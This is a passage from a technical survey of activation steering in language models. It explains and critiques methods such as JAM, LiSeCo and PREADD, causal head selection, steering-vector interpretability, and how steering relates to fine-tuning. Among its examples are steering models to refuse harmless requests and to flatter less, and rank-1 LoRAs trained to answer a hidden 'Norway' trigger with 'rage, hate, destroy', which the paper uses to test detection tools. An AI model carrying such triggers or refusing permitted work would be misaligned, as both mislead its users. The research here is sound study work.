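δ = 0.2 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8)

The move has length 1, and the activation ends at (1.6, −1.2). This point is on the boundary, since 3 × 1.6 − 4 × 1.2 = 0. A score of 0 favors neither label, so a program has to move the activation slightly further to change the label.

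This is the steering formula h + αv again. The direction v is w divided by its length, here (0.6, 0.8), and the strength α is the distance to the boundary. As with clamping, the strength depends on the activation being steered. An activation at (−2, −1) is 2 from the boundary and gets a push twice as strong, while one that already has label 1 gets no push. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) identifies fixed strength as a main weakness of contrastive activation addition, because it pushes some texts too far and others not far enough.

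Other researchers use the same geometry. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, derived the move from control theory and let the operator choose where it should end. Their probes output a probability, and an activation has probability p exactly when w·h + b equals ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting that value in place of zero gives

δ = w × (ln(p/(1 − p)) − w·h − b) / ‖w‖²

At p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero and this is the move to the boundary. Higher targets need longer moves. In the example above, the activation must move 1.92 to reach p = 0.99 and 2.84 to reach p = 0.9999, the target in *RAPTOR* (2026). JAM's move is about a third as long as the move to p = 0.9999, so it should disturb the text less, but it is also less likely to change what the later layers produce.

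Leaving good answers alone only helps if the classifier can recognise them. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) raises this problem for MERA, a method by Hedström and colleagues that also scales its push by the distance to a classifier's boundary. MERA relies on the texts it should leave alone resembling the examples of the wanted behaviour, and often they don't. JAM appears to run the same risk. Its harmlessness classifier was trained on pairs of assistant answers, and that training doesn't determine which side of the boundary a proof or a block of code will fall on.

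### Writing the answer again

The whole procedure has four steps.

1. **Extract.** The model answers the prompt without steering, and the program stores the activations of the last prompt token and the last answer token.
2. **Detect.** The program computes w·h + b. If the result is positive, the draft already has the attribute and can stand.
3. **Compute the move.** Otherwise the program works out δ as above.
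4. **Regenerate.** The program adds δ, and the model produces a new answer from the edited activations.

JAM can't detect a problem any earlier because of the tokens it reads. The last token of the answer has no activation until the model has finished writing, so the program always needs a complete draft, and an answer that fails the check costs a second round of generation. Huang and colleagues timed a steered answer at 2.25 seconds, compared with 1.22 seconds without steering, which is 84% longer. They describe the overhead as negligible in their introduction, and this is true of the calculation in steps 2 and 3, which amounts to a few dot products. It isn't true of the method as a user would experience it, and they do list the repeated generation as a limitation. (How this compares with the cost of fine-tuning depends on how many answers the model will write, which a later section takes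 up.)

The derivation guarantees only that the edited copy of h reaches the boundary. The new answer has a new last token with its own activation, which may fall on either side of the boundary.

Cheng and Amo Alonso check and edit the activation of each token as the model writes it, at every layer after the eighth, so they don't need a draft. They measured the effects on activations and on text separately. The edited activations fell in the target range in every test, as the formula requires. In the text, the share of toxic or negative continuations fell steadily as they lowered the target for toxicity or negative sentiment, but it didn't reach zero even at the most extreme setting. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore limit their guarantee to activations. Extending it to text would require, among other things, a probe that is correct everywhere in activation space.

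Their results also suggest that a more accurate probe does not always give better control. The probes reached nearly 100% accuracy at telling English from Spanish, about 90% for toxicity and about 80% for sentiment. Language was the easiest to steer, but sentiment could be steered over a wider range than toxicity, even though its probes were less accurate. Control also depended on the kind of prompt, at least for the small model Gemma-2-2b. When it was steered from English to Spanish, its text had an average probability of 0.913 of being Spanish on prompts like those in the training data, but only 0.287 when the prompts were pieces of code, and it often produced French or Portuguese instead. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B scored 0.889 and 0.931 on the same code prompts. JAM's classifiers had far fewer training examples than these probes, which used 24,000 for toxicity and sentiment, so unfamiliar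 prompts are a greater concern for JAM.

### Results on Llama and Mistral

Huang and colleagues tested JAM on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They scored the answers by their overlap with reference answers, by perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, lower for more predictable text), and by having GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, choose the better of two answers. None of these measures honesty or harmlessness directly. An answer can share most of its words with the reference and still get the one important fact wrong, and a false answer can have low perplexity if it is fluent.

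The JAM paper reports that the method improved several scores by up to 10% and won most of the comparisons that GPT-4 judged. But on Mistral those comparisons were close to a tie, so the evidence for a general improvement in quality comes mainly from Llama.

The toxicity results have the same pattern. On Llama, toxicity fell 27%, from 0.122 to 0.089. On Mistral it fell 9%, from 0.011 to 0.010, but Mistral's answers had so little toxicity to begin with that the test could hardly show whether JAM works on that model.

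The earlier method that Huang and colleagues compared with JAM changes the decoding rule and leaves the activations alone. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, run the model on two versions of the text at every step, one as it stands and one with a sentence in front announcing that what follows is threatening, sexually explicit or profane. For each candidate token x they compute

d = log P(x | prefix, text) − log P(x | text)

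and replace the token's ordinary log-probability with

log P(x | text) + αd

Here α again sets the strength, but it multiplies a difference between log-probabilities rather than a vector. The method is ordinary prompting when α = 1, and it pushes away from whatever the prefix encourages when α = −1. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.02 without the prefix and 0.08 with it, while the word "and" has a probability of 0.05 in both cases. With α = −1, the insult's new value is 0.02² / 0.08 = 0.005, a quarter of what it was, and "and" stays at 0.05, before the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

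PREADD is a reasonable baseline. Pei and colleagues tested it with OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, on the 1,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of more than 100,000 prompts with toxicity scores. PREADD reduced average toxicity from 0.375 to 0.299. Adding an instruction not to be toxic before the prompt instead raised it to 0.441, probably because OPT-6.7B had no training in following instructions and the instruction introduced the topic. Human raters judged 43.8% of continuations toxic with PREADD and 56.0% without it, but they also judged fewer continuations fluent, 56.5% compared with 61.5%. Pei and colleagues warn that strengths above 2.5 tend to produce nonsense, so the method has a limited useful range, as steering does. Its toxicity scores can't be compared directly with JAM's because the models differ.

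On Llama, JAM raised the harmlessness score from 0.205 without steering to 0.250, a gain of 22%. In their abstract, Huang and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 22% over previous methods of controlling text, but the results section ties that figure to this comparison with the unsteered model, not to a comparison with PREADD or any other control method.

The gain may also be very small in absolute terms. All the harmlessness scores are multiples of 0.005, as they would be if each were a share of 200 answers. If so, JAM improved the result by nine answers. If the two runs were independent samples of 200, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Comparing the runs prompt by prompt could be more sensitive, so JAM may well have a real effect on harmlessness, but the 22% gain is poor evidence of one.

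The baselines include no fine-tuned model, which is the most serious gap for a comparison with fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues object to fine-tuning because it needs a lot of computation, scales badly to many attributes and doesn't guarantee the desired result. All three objections may be right, but they didn't test them. HH-RLHF was made to provide preferences for fine-tuning, so they could have trained a LoRA on the same examples as the classifiers and compared its answers with JAM's. Cheng and Amo Alonso came somewhat closer by including prompted, instruction-tuned versions of their models among the baselines, but those models had been trained to follow instructions in general, not on the attribute in question.

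### Does one attribute cause another?

Huang and colleagues make a further claim, that they found causal relationships between honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness inside the model. Their test takes an answer that lacks one attribute, the supposed cause, and moves its activation across that attribute's boundary. It then applies the classifier for a second attribute, the supposed effect, and records how much the score has changed. They report the results as correlation coefficients:

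| Moved towards | Honesty | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | – | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | 0.63 | – | 0.24 |
| Harmlessness | 0.61 | 0.59 | – |

The test does intervene on an activation, but the model doesn't write anything afterwards. Let v be the direction of the first classifier and u the direction of the second, both with length 1. The change in the second score is

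φ = |u·(h + αv) − u·h| = |α(u·v)|

The linear representation hypothesis predicts a side effect of this size on a second concept. The predicted size depends only on α, the distance the activation had to move, and u·v, the cosine of the angle between the two classifiers' directions. The layers after layer 20 do not affect it.

In the earlier example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) be the direction for harmlessness, and suppose the honesty classifier has u = (1, 0). Moving h from (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2) raises the honesty score from 1 to 1.6. The increase of 0.6 is the distance moved, 1, multiplied by the cosine between u and v, 0.6. If the honesty classifier instead had u = (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to v, its score would be 2 both before and after the move. We could have predicted both changes from the classifiers' weights alone, without running the language model.

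The angles are still useful as a warning of possible side effects. But each angle compares two classifiers, which may agree for reasons that have little to do with the model's behaviour. For instance, well-written answers could be more common among the positive examples for both attributes. Huang and colleagues report p-values as low as about 10⁻²⁵⁰, which make it very unlikely that the correlations arose by chance. But these p-values don't rule out overlap in the qualities the classifiers were trained on, because that would also produce correlations that are not due to chance.

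The differences between the two directions of each test are no more informative. Moving towards harmlessness gives a correlation of 0.61 with honesty, while moving towards honesty gives only 0.23 with harmlessness. This gap doesn't show that harmlessness causes honesty more than the reverse. The angle between two vectors is the same whichever one comes first, so the gap must come from the answers in each test and where they lay relative to the boundaries. To find out whether making a model more harmless also makes it more honest, researchers would have to steer it towards harmlessness, let it write, and have someone check the new answers for honesty.

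Qiu, Fang and Kang (2025), in *Towards Controllable and Explainable Text Generation via Causal Intervention in LLMs*, also base their method on causation, but they replace part of the activation, whereas JAM adds to it. For each attribute they learn a mask that selects at most 10% of the numbers in the activation, and they overwrite those numbers with learned values for the desired setting, such as "formal". The model generates the text only once, but the masks and values need training first. They report that 92.3% of outputs had the right style, compared with 85.4% for JAM, and that 90.1% had the right sentiment, compared with 88.8%. These comparisons need caution, because Qiu and colleagues never name the language model they used, and the paper they cite for one baseline, Magicdec, is about generating text faster. Their table of "causal attribution" scores lists for JAM the values they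 report for their own method in the abstract, apparently because the row labels are misaligned. They also attribute JAM's extra computation to repeated gradient updates, which JAM doesn't use. The training objective is puzzling too, because one of its terms penalises any difference between the outputs for two settings of an attribute. As printed, that term is smallest when switching from formal to informal has no effect on the text.

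## Does a direction that reads a property also control it?

A direction that reads a property does not necessarily control it. A linear probe is trained only to separate two groups of activations, and it can do that using numbers that the model's later layers ignore. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both higher when the subject of a sentence is plural, and the later layers use only the first to choose between "run" and "runs". If plural sentences give (1, 3) and singular ones give (−1, −3), the probe that separates them by the widest gap points along (1, 3) and classifies every sentence correctly, but a push of length 1 along that direction raises the first number by only 0.32. A probe that reads only the second number would be just as accurate, but steering along its direction would never change the verb.

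To find out whether a direction controls a property, researchers have to move the activation along it, measure the change in the output, and check that unrelated properties stay the same. JAM's test of causation did only the first of these, because the model generated no text from the moved activations.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets a two-way standard: adding the direction should produce the behaviour, and removing it should suppress the behaviour. If v has length 1, removing it means replacing h with

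h − (h·v)v

which leaves no component along v. The second half of the test matters if a model has two separate routes to refusing a request. Adding a vector for one of them will make it refuse, but removing that vector will not stop it from refusing.

### Completeness and selectivity

An edit can change the intended property too little or change other properties too much. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, score these failures separately. Their main example is subject-verb agreement. After "The key to the cabinets", the verb depends on "key", not "cabinets". An edit meant to turn "is" into "are" should change the subject's number from singular to plural in the activation without changing the number of "cabinets".

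The researchers train two extra probes, called validation probes, one for each noun's number. They use separate data, balanced so that the two nouns' numbers are nearly independent. Otherwise the probe for "key" could rely on the number of "cabinets". They don't use the validation probes to make the edit, and they train them only on unedited activations.

Both scores use the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

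completeness = 1 − distance(subject probe after the edit, certainty of the target value)

selectivity = 1 − distance(other probe after the edit, other probe before it) / (largest possible distance)

Suppose that after the edit the subject probe gives plural a probability of 0.9 and singular 0.1. The target is 1 and 0, so the distance is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9. The other probe classifies the second noun as absent, singular or plural, and its probabilities move from (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), a distance of 0.2. The largest possible distance from the starting point is 0.9, with all the probability on singular, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or 0.78. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which Khorasani and colleagues call reliability, is 0.83.

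Completeness and selectivity can rank methods quite differently. AlterRep, an older method that edits activations using a probe's weights, was more complete than the new method but less selective on both Pythia-70M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On sentences from Wikipedia, with the small model Pythia-70M, AlterRep scored 0.995 for completeness and 0.323 for selectivity, compared with 0.934 and 0.854 for the new method. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlterRep scored 0.949 and 0.654, compared with 0.941 and 0.812.

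Khorasani and colleagues' own method needs no probe to make the edit. Because token scores are dot products with stored vectors, the direction that most efficiently raises "are" relative to "is" in the last layer is

v = w_are − w_is

where w is the stored vector. It isn't always the best choice. In one test on Llama, involving a more complicated sentence structure, its selectivity fell to 0.465 and a probe-based method was much more reliable.

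Completeness and selectivity are probe readings, despite the word "causal" in the paper's title, and neither measures which verb the model writes. That matters little for an edit in the last layer, because the change in the verb's score can be calculated from the edit. The experiment in effect tests the reverse question, whether changing a direction that must control the verb also changes the probes' readings accordingly. The guarantee of control is weaker in earlier layers. It also depends on knowing the right words in advance, and there is no pair of words whose difference represents honesty.

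### Choosing attention heads by their effect

Refusal, flattery and literary style are spread over a whole answer, so Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, measure effects on the probability of entire answers. They look for attention heads that act as mediators, which are parts of the model through which a change in the prompt changes the answer.

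1. The researchers write 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour. One pair is "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and the same request with "verse" in place of "prose". The model answers both, and an LLM judge confirms that only the second answer is in verse.
2. A program runs the model on the prose prompt but replaces the output of one attention head with the output that the same head gave on the verse prompt. Researchers call this activation patching.
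3. With the replacement in place, the program computes the probability of each of the two answers from step 1. The model doesn't need to write a new answer and nobody needs to grade one.
4. The head's score is log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer), averaged over the pairs.
5. The program repeats this for every head, ranks the heads, and steers only the highest-scoring few percent.

For example, if patching one head gives log-probabilities of −60 for the verse answer and −45 for the prose answer, its score is −15. If patching another head gives −70 and −42, that head scores −28 and ranks lower. Both scores are negative because the prompt is still a request for prose. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a head can score well by making every token of the verse answer slightly more likely.

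Step 2 needs a separate run for each head, which takes a lot of compute. A shortcut called attribution patching computes how fast the score in step 4 changes as each head's output changes, then multiplies that rate by the difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts to cover all the heads, and in these experiments the heads selected this way worked just as well.

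Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared this with choosing the heads whose probes are most accurate, as inference-time intervention does. Both approaches then used the same steering vectors, so the comparison isolates the choice between heads that *carry* information about a behaviour and heads that *change* it. The tests covered three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if an LLM judge gave it full marks for showing the behaviour, for relevance and for fluency. With difference in means as the steering vector, the success rates, averaged over the three models, were:

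| Behaviour | Heads chosen by effect | Heads chosen by probe | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Criticising a user's text | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Writing verse | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

These rates are low because each is an average over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, many of them useless. For verse, in the last row, the probes did hardly better than chance at finding heads worth steering. Over all tasks and steering methods, the averages were 0.40 for heads chosen by effect, 0.34 for heads chosen by probes and 0.27 for random heads. Ranking heads by the effect of setting their output to zero gave 0.26, so the heads whose removal has the largest effect are not generally the best ones to steer.

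The ranking also depends on how the heads are then edited. When the edit overwrote a head's output with its average over the contrasting prompts, choosing heads with probes worked much better for verse than choosing them by effect on two of the three models, scoring 0.45 against 0.20 on Qwen and 0.33 against 0.13 on SOLAR. Training the edit instead of averaging activations apparently makes up for a poor choice of heads, since choosing by effect was then significantly better in only 44% of comparisons, compared with 94% for difference in means.

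Choosing heads carefully may not be necessary. On Qwen, adding the difference in means to every head at a strength of 1 succeeded on 94% of prompts for refusal, 100% for criticism and 94% for verse. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that steering all heads sometimes works equally well, and expect selection to matter more for subtler goals. With the right settings, though, their method achieved at least 80% success by steering at most 5% of heads in every case except refusal on SOLAR.

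All these figures come from the same 50 prompts used to make the steering vectors. On new datasets, the success rate was 40–80% for refusal, 20–80% for verse and only 10–30% for criticism, which the paper treats as a test of reducing sycophancy. The drop for criticism may be due to the prompts used to make its vector, which contrast statements such as "I love this haiku" and "I hate this haiku", each followed by a request for a critique. A flattering model will criticise a poem that the user claims to hate, so the vector may just make the model respond as if the user disliked the poem. Its answers would then be more critical, but it would still be agreeing with the user.

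### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The same direction can also work on one text and fail on another. Shafran and Geva (2026) explain this in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* by splitting a direction's effect into three factors. They measure a concept by the total probability of next tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal.

A small push v changes the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Write Δz for the list of changes, which is the Jacobian at that activation multiplied by v. The softmax function then changes each token's probability by approximately

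Δpᵢ = pᵢ(Δzᵢ − average of Δz)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token therefore gains only if its score rises by more than the average. Let r be a list with 1 for every token that expresses the concept and 0 for the rest. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and Δz, and a covariance is always the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

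change in the concept's probability ≈ SD(Δz) × SD(r) × Corr(r, Δz)

The first factor is capacity, which is how much the push moves the scores relative to one another. The second is responsiveness, which equals √(q(1 − q)) because r contains only ones and zeros, where q is the probability that the concept's tokens already have. The third is alignment, which is high when the scores that rise are those of the concept's tokens.

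Suppose the only possible next words are "please" with a probability of 0.2, "now" with 0.5 and "the" with 0.3. A politeness vector raises the scores of "please" and "now" by 1 each. The average rise is 0.7, so "please" gains 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and "now" gains 0.15. Capacity is 0.46, responsiveness 0.40 and alignment 0.33, and their product is 0.06, the same as the gain for "please". Alignment is poor because the vector raises the score of an impatient word as much as that of a polite one. If "please" had started at 0.0001, responsiveness would have been 0.01, and even a well-aligned vector would have raised its probability very little.

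Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated. At a typical activation, the later layers were sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the thousands available. Directions from difference in means had 26% more capacity than those from probes, which supports the earlier doubts about using probe weights as steering vectors.

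The model's responsiveness limits what any direction can do, however researchers found it. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%, and random directions showed the same pattern. That 2.5% still includes many options, about 3,200 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, but the result suggests that steering mostly promotes words the model was already somewhat likely to write.

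To study alignment, the researchers calculated the best direction for a concept separately in different texts. In most of the models, these directions had cosines below 0.2 with each other, so they were closer to perpendicular than to parallel. A direction taken from one text kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. One example uses the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". A vector for green added at the last token has high capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. When added seven tokens earlier, at the word "green", it has an alignment of 0.88 and an estimated effect on the answer 3.2 times as large.

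To see how much the factors matter in ordinary text, Shafran and Geva steered with difference in means on 16,000 web passages and compared the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness alone by 95%. When alignment was low, adding a concept's own vector could make the concept less likely. Some of this follows from the mathematics, because the estimated effect is the product of the factors. The experiment adds evidence that the estimate holds at realistic steering strengths and that unfavourable cases are common. It covers concepts with characteristic words, so it provides less evidence about behaviour such as honesty, which can be expressed in almost any wording.

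Shafran and Geva also used this analysis to make probes better at steering. They found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity and trained probes that could use only those. The median steering score rose by 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. An ordinary probe evidently gets a little of its accuracy from directions that have almost no influence on the output. However, the restricted probes often steered only about as well as difference in means, so developers who just want a steering vector can usually use that simpler method.

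### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt's counterexamples challenge both testable claims of the linear representation hypothesis. In one, a single direction steers the model on four tasks, each at a different strength. This contradicts the claim that scaling a direction changes the intensity of a property, because each strength affects only its own task.

A second experiment tests the claim that adding steering vectors combines their effects. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model well towards a different task. When both are added at once, the model performs a third, unrelated task instead of combining the first two.

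Nothing in a transformer's design rules this out, because the layers after the edit are not linear. Many networks use neurons that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Three of them can compute

max(0, α − 1) − 2 max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

which is 0 at α = 1, 1 at α = 2, and 0 again from α = 3 onwards. It responds to one range of strengths and ignores everything above and below. Several such groups with different thresholds could respond to several strengths of one vector. Similarly, a neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the amounts of two vectors, stays at zero when either amount is 1 and the other is 0, but becomes active when both are 1. Hewitt's vectors may exploit something more complicated, but ordinary parts of a network are enough to produce both effects.

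An obvious objection is that the vectors are artificial, because gradient descent can find directions that the model never uses when it processes normal text. An average of activations over real texts, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, might better show how the model represents concepts. Hewitt replies that trained vectors generally steer better than averages and reduce the quality of the text less, so calling them unnatural seems arbitrary. Researchers also don't agree on what counts as a basic feature. Hewitt accepts that someone may yet define naturalness in a way that excludes the counterexamples, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to state their definition.

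Hewitt also grants that other directions may be perfectly linear and that additive steering often works well. But the advice to test interventions thoroughly instead of trusting the geometry also applies to vectors that aren't artificial. Shafran and Geva used plain averages and still found contexts in which a vector suppressed the concept it represents.

### What makes a steering vector interpretable?

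People call a steering vector interpretable when they can name it, but the name may describe the examples that produced the vector, the text the model writes under its influence, or a quantity the model computes with. A vector made from cautious and reckless answers could fit the label "risk-taking" in one of these senses but not the others. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering to four models while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. The directions that changed the models' self-reports were largely separate from those that changed their behavior. A developer who checked a vector only against the questionnaire could therefore give it a name that doesn't describe its effect on decisions.

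A steering vector's name is hardest to justify when it refers to something inside the model. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking it down with a sparse autoencoder should reveal that concept's feature. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model, the right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Poor feature labels could also produce this result, but it is consistent with Shafran and Geva's finding about capacity. If the later layers respond to only about 1% of directions at a time, two vectors can differ greatly along the rest and still have nearly the same effect, so we can't infer from that effect which vector the model uses.

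One way to avoid the problem is to design the model around named directions. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) learns a vector for each concept during training and uses it to make predictions. An operator steers the model by adding that same vector, so they don't need to estimate one after training. They still need to measure its effect, because the same strength changes the output more for some concepts than for others.

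For ordinary models, researchers have begun training other language models to interpret directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced an autoencoder with two parts. One part writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both parts for an accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the description to be faithful, so it may sound plausible and still be wrong.

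De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a model to write examples instead of descriptions. They start with a copy of the model under study, insert the direction v into its activations, and have it write a short text x. They then run the original model on x, without v, and score the text by

s = the highest cosine between v and the activation of any token in x

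The copy first learns from texts paired with their activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for texts with higher scores. No one has to label anything, and anyone can check an example by running the original model on it. When the researchers tested activations from unseen web text, the best of 64 examples had an average similarity of 0.87 after they subtracted what all activations have in common, compared with 0.60 for the best match from a search through 10 million tokens of real text.

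To test the method on steering vectors, De Schamphelaere and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B and two kinds of vector that the example writer had never seen in training. For 334 concepts they computed a difference in means, and for 119 behaviours they trained a vector by gradient descent. An LLM judge read eight texts for each vector and picked the matching concept from ten candidates:

| What the judge read | Averaged vectors | Trained vectors |
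|---|---|---|
| Examples written for the direction | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Summary of the top J-lens words | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Best matches in 10 million tokens of text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Text from the steered model itself | 85.6% | 86.8% |

The differences between examples and descriptions are within the margin of error. A single example was enough to identify 93.7% of the averaged vectors, and examples were about a quarter as long as descriptions. The test involved choosing from ten candidates, which is easier than naming a concept with no hints, although an untrained copy of the model scored only 19.5%.

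The examples show what a direction *reads*, because the score is higher for text whose activations point along v. This suits averaged vectors particularly well, since they are computed from texts that contain the concept. Only the last row of the table tests what happens when v is added. In that test, the steered model's writing revealed the concept less often than the examples did for averaged vectors, but equally often for trained vectors, which researchers had optimised for their effect. A developer can use the tool to discover that a "politeness" vector also contains length or formality, but still has to generate text with the steered model to find out which of these the vector changes.

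The method also fails for some features. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried it on 512 features from a sparse autoencoder, 6.5% stayed inactive on all 64 examples. Features for the position of text in lists and tables failed far more often than features for topics, perhaps because they depend on surrounding text that a direction alone doesn't specify.

They also applied it to fine-tuned models in which reading and control are separate by construction. A rank-1 LoRA has a single row, A, whose dot product with the input sets how strongly the change applies, and a single column, B, which sets the direction of the change. The researchers trained 32 of these LoRAs to respond to a theme, for instance by making the model write "rage, hate, destroy" after a mention of travelling to Norway. Given only A, the reading direction, the example writer named the trigger in 69% of its texts when the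 researchers chose the better of the direction's two signs. Given B, the direction that the LoRA writes into the residual stream, the example writer produced words from the hidden response in 85%.

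## How far are steering and fine-tuning the same operation?

A rank-1 LoRA measures its input along one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the layer's output. The added direction acts much like a steering vector. In two cases, an engineer can replace a steering edit with a weight change, or the reverse, without altering any of the model's outputs. In other cases, the two match only approximately, and how closely depends a good deal on what the model learned in fine-tuning.

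### A fixed vector is a bias

A linear layer computes Wx + b from its input x, where W is a matrix of weights and b, the bias, is a constant vector. Steering the layer's output gives

(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with bias b + αv. The equality holds for every input and every steering strength. It also covers steering in the residual stream, because each transformer layer ends with a linear step whose output is added directly to the stream. Adding a vector just after that step has the same effect as adding it to the step's bias.

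The equality holds only when the same vector is added at every token. Activation addition edits only some of the prompt's tokens, which a stored bias cannot do. Moving αv into the bias lets the model run at its original speed, but an operator can no longer change α between requests.

### A strength that depends on the activation

Clamping and JAM push some activations harder than others. In the simplest edit of this kind, the strength is a dot product u·h, so it grows in proportion to how far the activation already points along some direction u:

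h + (u·h)v = (I + vuᵀ)h

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and vuᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢuⱼ. Every row of vuᵀ is a multiple of u, which makes it a rank-one matrix. For example, if u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and h = (2, 3), then u·h = 2, and the edit moves h to (2, 5). Multiplying h by I + vuᵀ, which has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), gives the same result.

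If a single weight matrix produced the activation, so that h = Wx, then

(I + vuᵀ)Wx = (W + v(uᵀW))x

Steering is then the same as adding the rank-one matrix v(uᵀW) to W. In LoRA's notation, B is v and A is uᵀW. Removing a direction, h − (h·v)v, is the special case where u = −v.

An activation in the residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. No single matrix produced it, so no change to a single matrix can reproduce a steering edit there.

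### What other weight changes can do

A weight change of rank r adds r directions, each with its own strength computed from the input:

(ΔW)x = (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer legal questions formally and cooking questions in rhyme. A fixed vector pushes both kinds of answer towards the same mixture of formality and rhyme. A rank-one edit can detect cooking and add rhyme in proportion to how strongly it detects it, but it can add only one direction. A rank-two edit can detect each topic separately and add a different direction for each.

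Fine-tuning can also change matrices that steering does not change. Some of them determine which earlier tokens attention reads from, and others determine which inputs activate a neuron. Steering can affect both only by changing the activations that those matrices receive.

A fixed vector can have different effects on different texts, because the layers after the edit are not linear. It therefore takes experiments to find out how much of fine-tuning's flexibility a developer needs.

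### The first-order equivalence

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared steering and fine-tuning for small changes, where a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line near the starting point, is accurate. For example, squaring 2.1 instead of 2 raises the result by 0.41, and the straight-line estimate is 0.4. Squaring 3 instead of 2 raises it by 5, but the estimate is 4. The step is ten times larger and the error is a hundred times larger, so results that rely on this approximation apply only to small edits.

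They analysed the feed-forward step that most current models use:

GLU(h) = W_d[φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)]

The matrices W_g and W_u each multiply the activation. The function φ transforms each entry of W_g's result nonlinearly, ⊙ multiplies the two results entry by entry, and W_d maps the product back to the stream. We write m for everything inside the brackets.

If we change the activation by a small Δh, the output changes only through the terms W_gΔh and W_uΔh. If we change the weights instead, the terms (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h appear in exactly the same places in the formula, and there is one extra term, (ΔW_d)m. Steering before the feed-forward step can therefore imitate a change to the two reading matrices when

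W_gΔh = (ΔW_g)h and W_uΔh = (ΔW_u)h

but it has no term that corresponds to the change in W_d.

This equivalence is weaker than its name suggests. A single Δh has to satisfy both equations. The reading matrices usually output more numbers than h contains, so an arbitrary weight change leaves more equations than unknowns. Steering *after* the feed-forward step avoids this problem. Adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original outputs of that step reproduces the effect of fine-tuning on it for a given token, if the added vector can vary from token to token.

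### Where the analysis says to steer

Adila and colleagues extend this reasoning from the feed-forward step to the whole layer. For each activation they define an ideal edit, which they call the oracle:

δh = h_fine-tuned − h_original

Adding the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations to the base model's activation would reproduce the fine-tuned activation exactly. This oracle edit isn't practical, since it needs the fine-tuned model, but it shows what a steering edit has to achieve. Editing only the feed-forward output misses the changes fine-tuning makes to attention and those already in the residual stream from earlier layers. In a small Llama model, the feed-forward output was only 40–70% as large as the layer's total output, and Adila and colleagues conclude that steering there covers at most 70% of the change from fine-tuning. The measurement doesn't quite establish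 that, because it compares the sizes of the outputs, not how much fine-tuning changes them. Their recommendation to steer the residual stream after the layer has added everything to it, a location they call post-block, is still sensible.

Post-block steering can also approximate an edit to the feed-forward output. The approximation is good when the feed-forward step preserves the geometry of the data, so that texts with similar activations before the step still have similar activations after it.

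Steering and fine-tuning differ even in a very small example. Suppose the residual stream carries a single number x and the feed-forward step computes F(x) = max(0, x), so the layer outputs x + F(x). We instead want the layer to output the absolute value of x, which equals −x + 2F(x).

- Fine-tuning the output weight gives x + cF(x). At x = −1 this is −1 for every c, because F is zero there.
- Steering after the layer multiplies the whole sum, giving k(x + F(x)). We need k = −1 to get the right answer at x = −1, but k = ½ to get it at x = 1.
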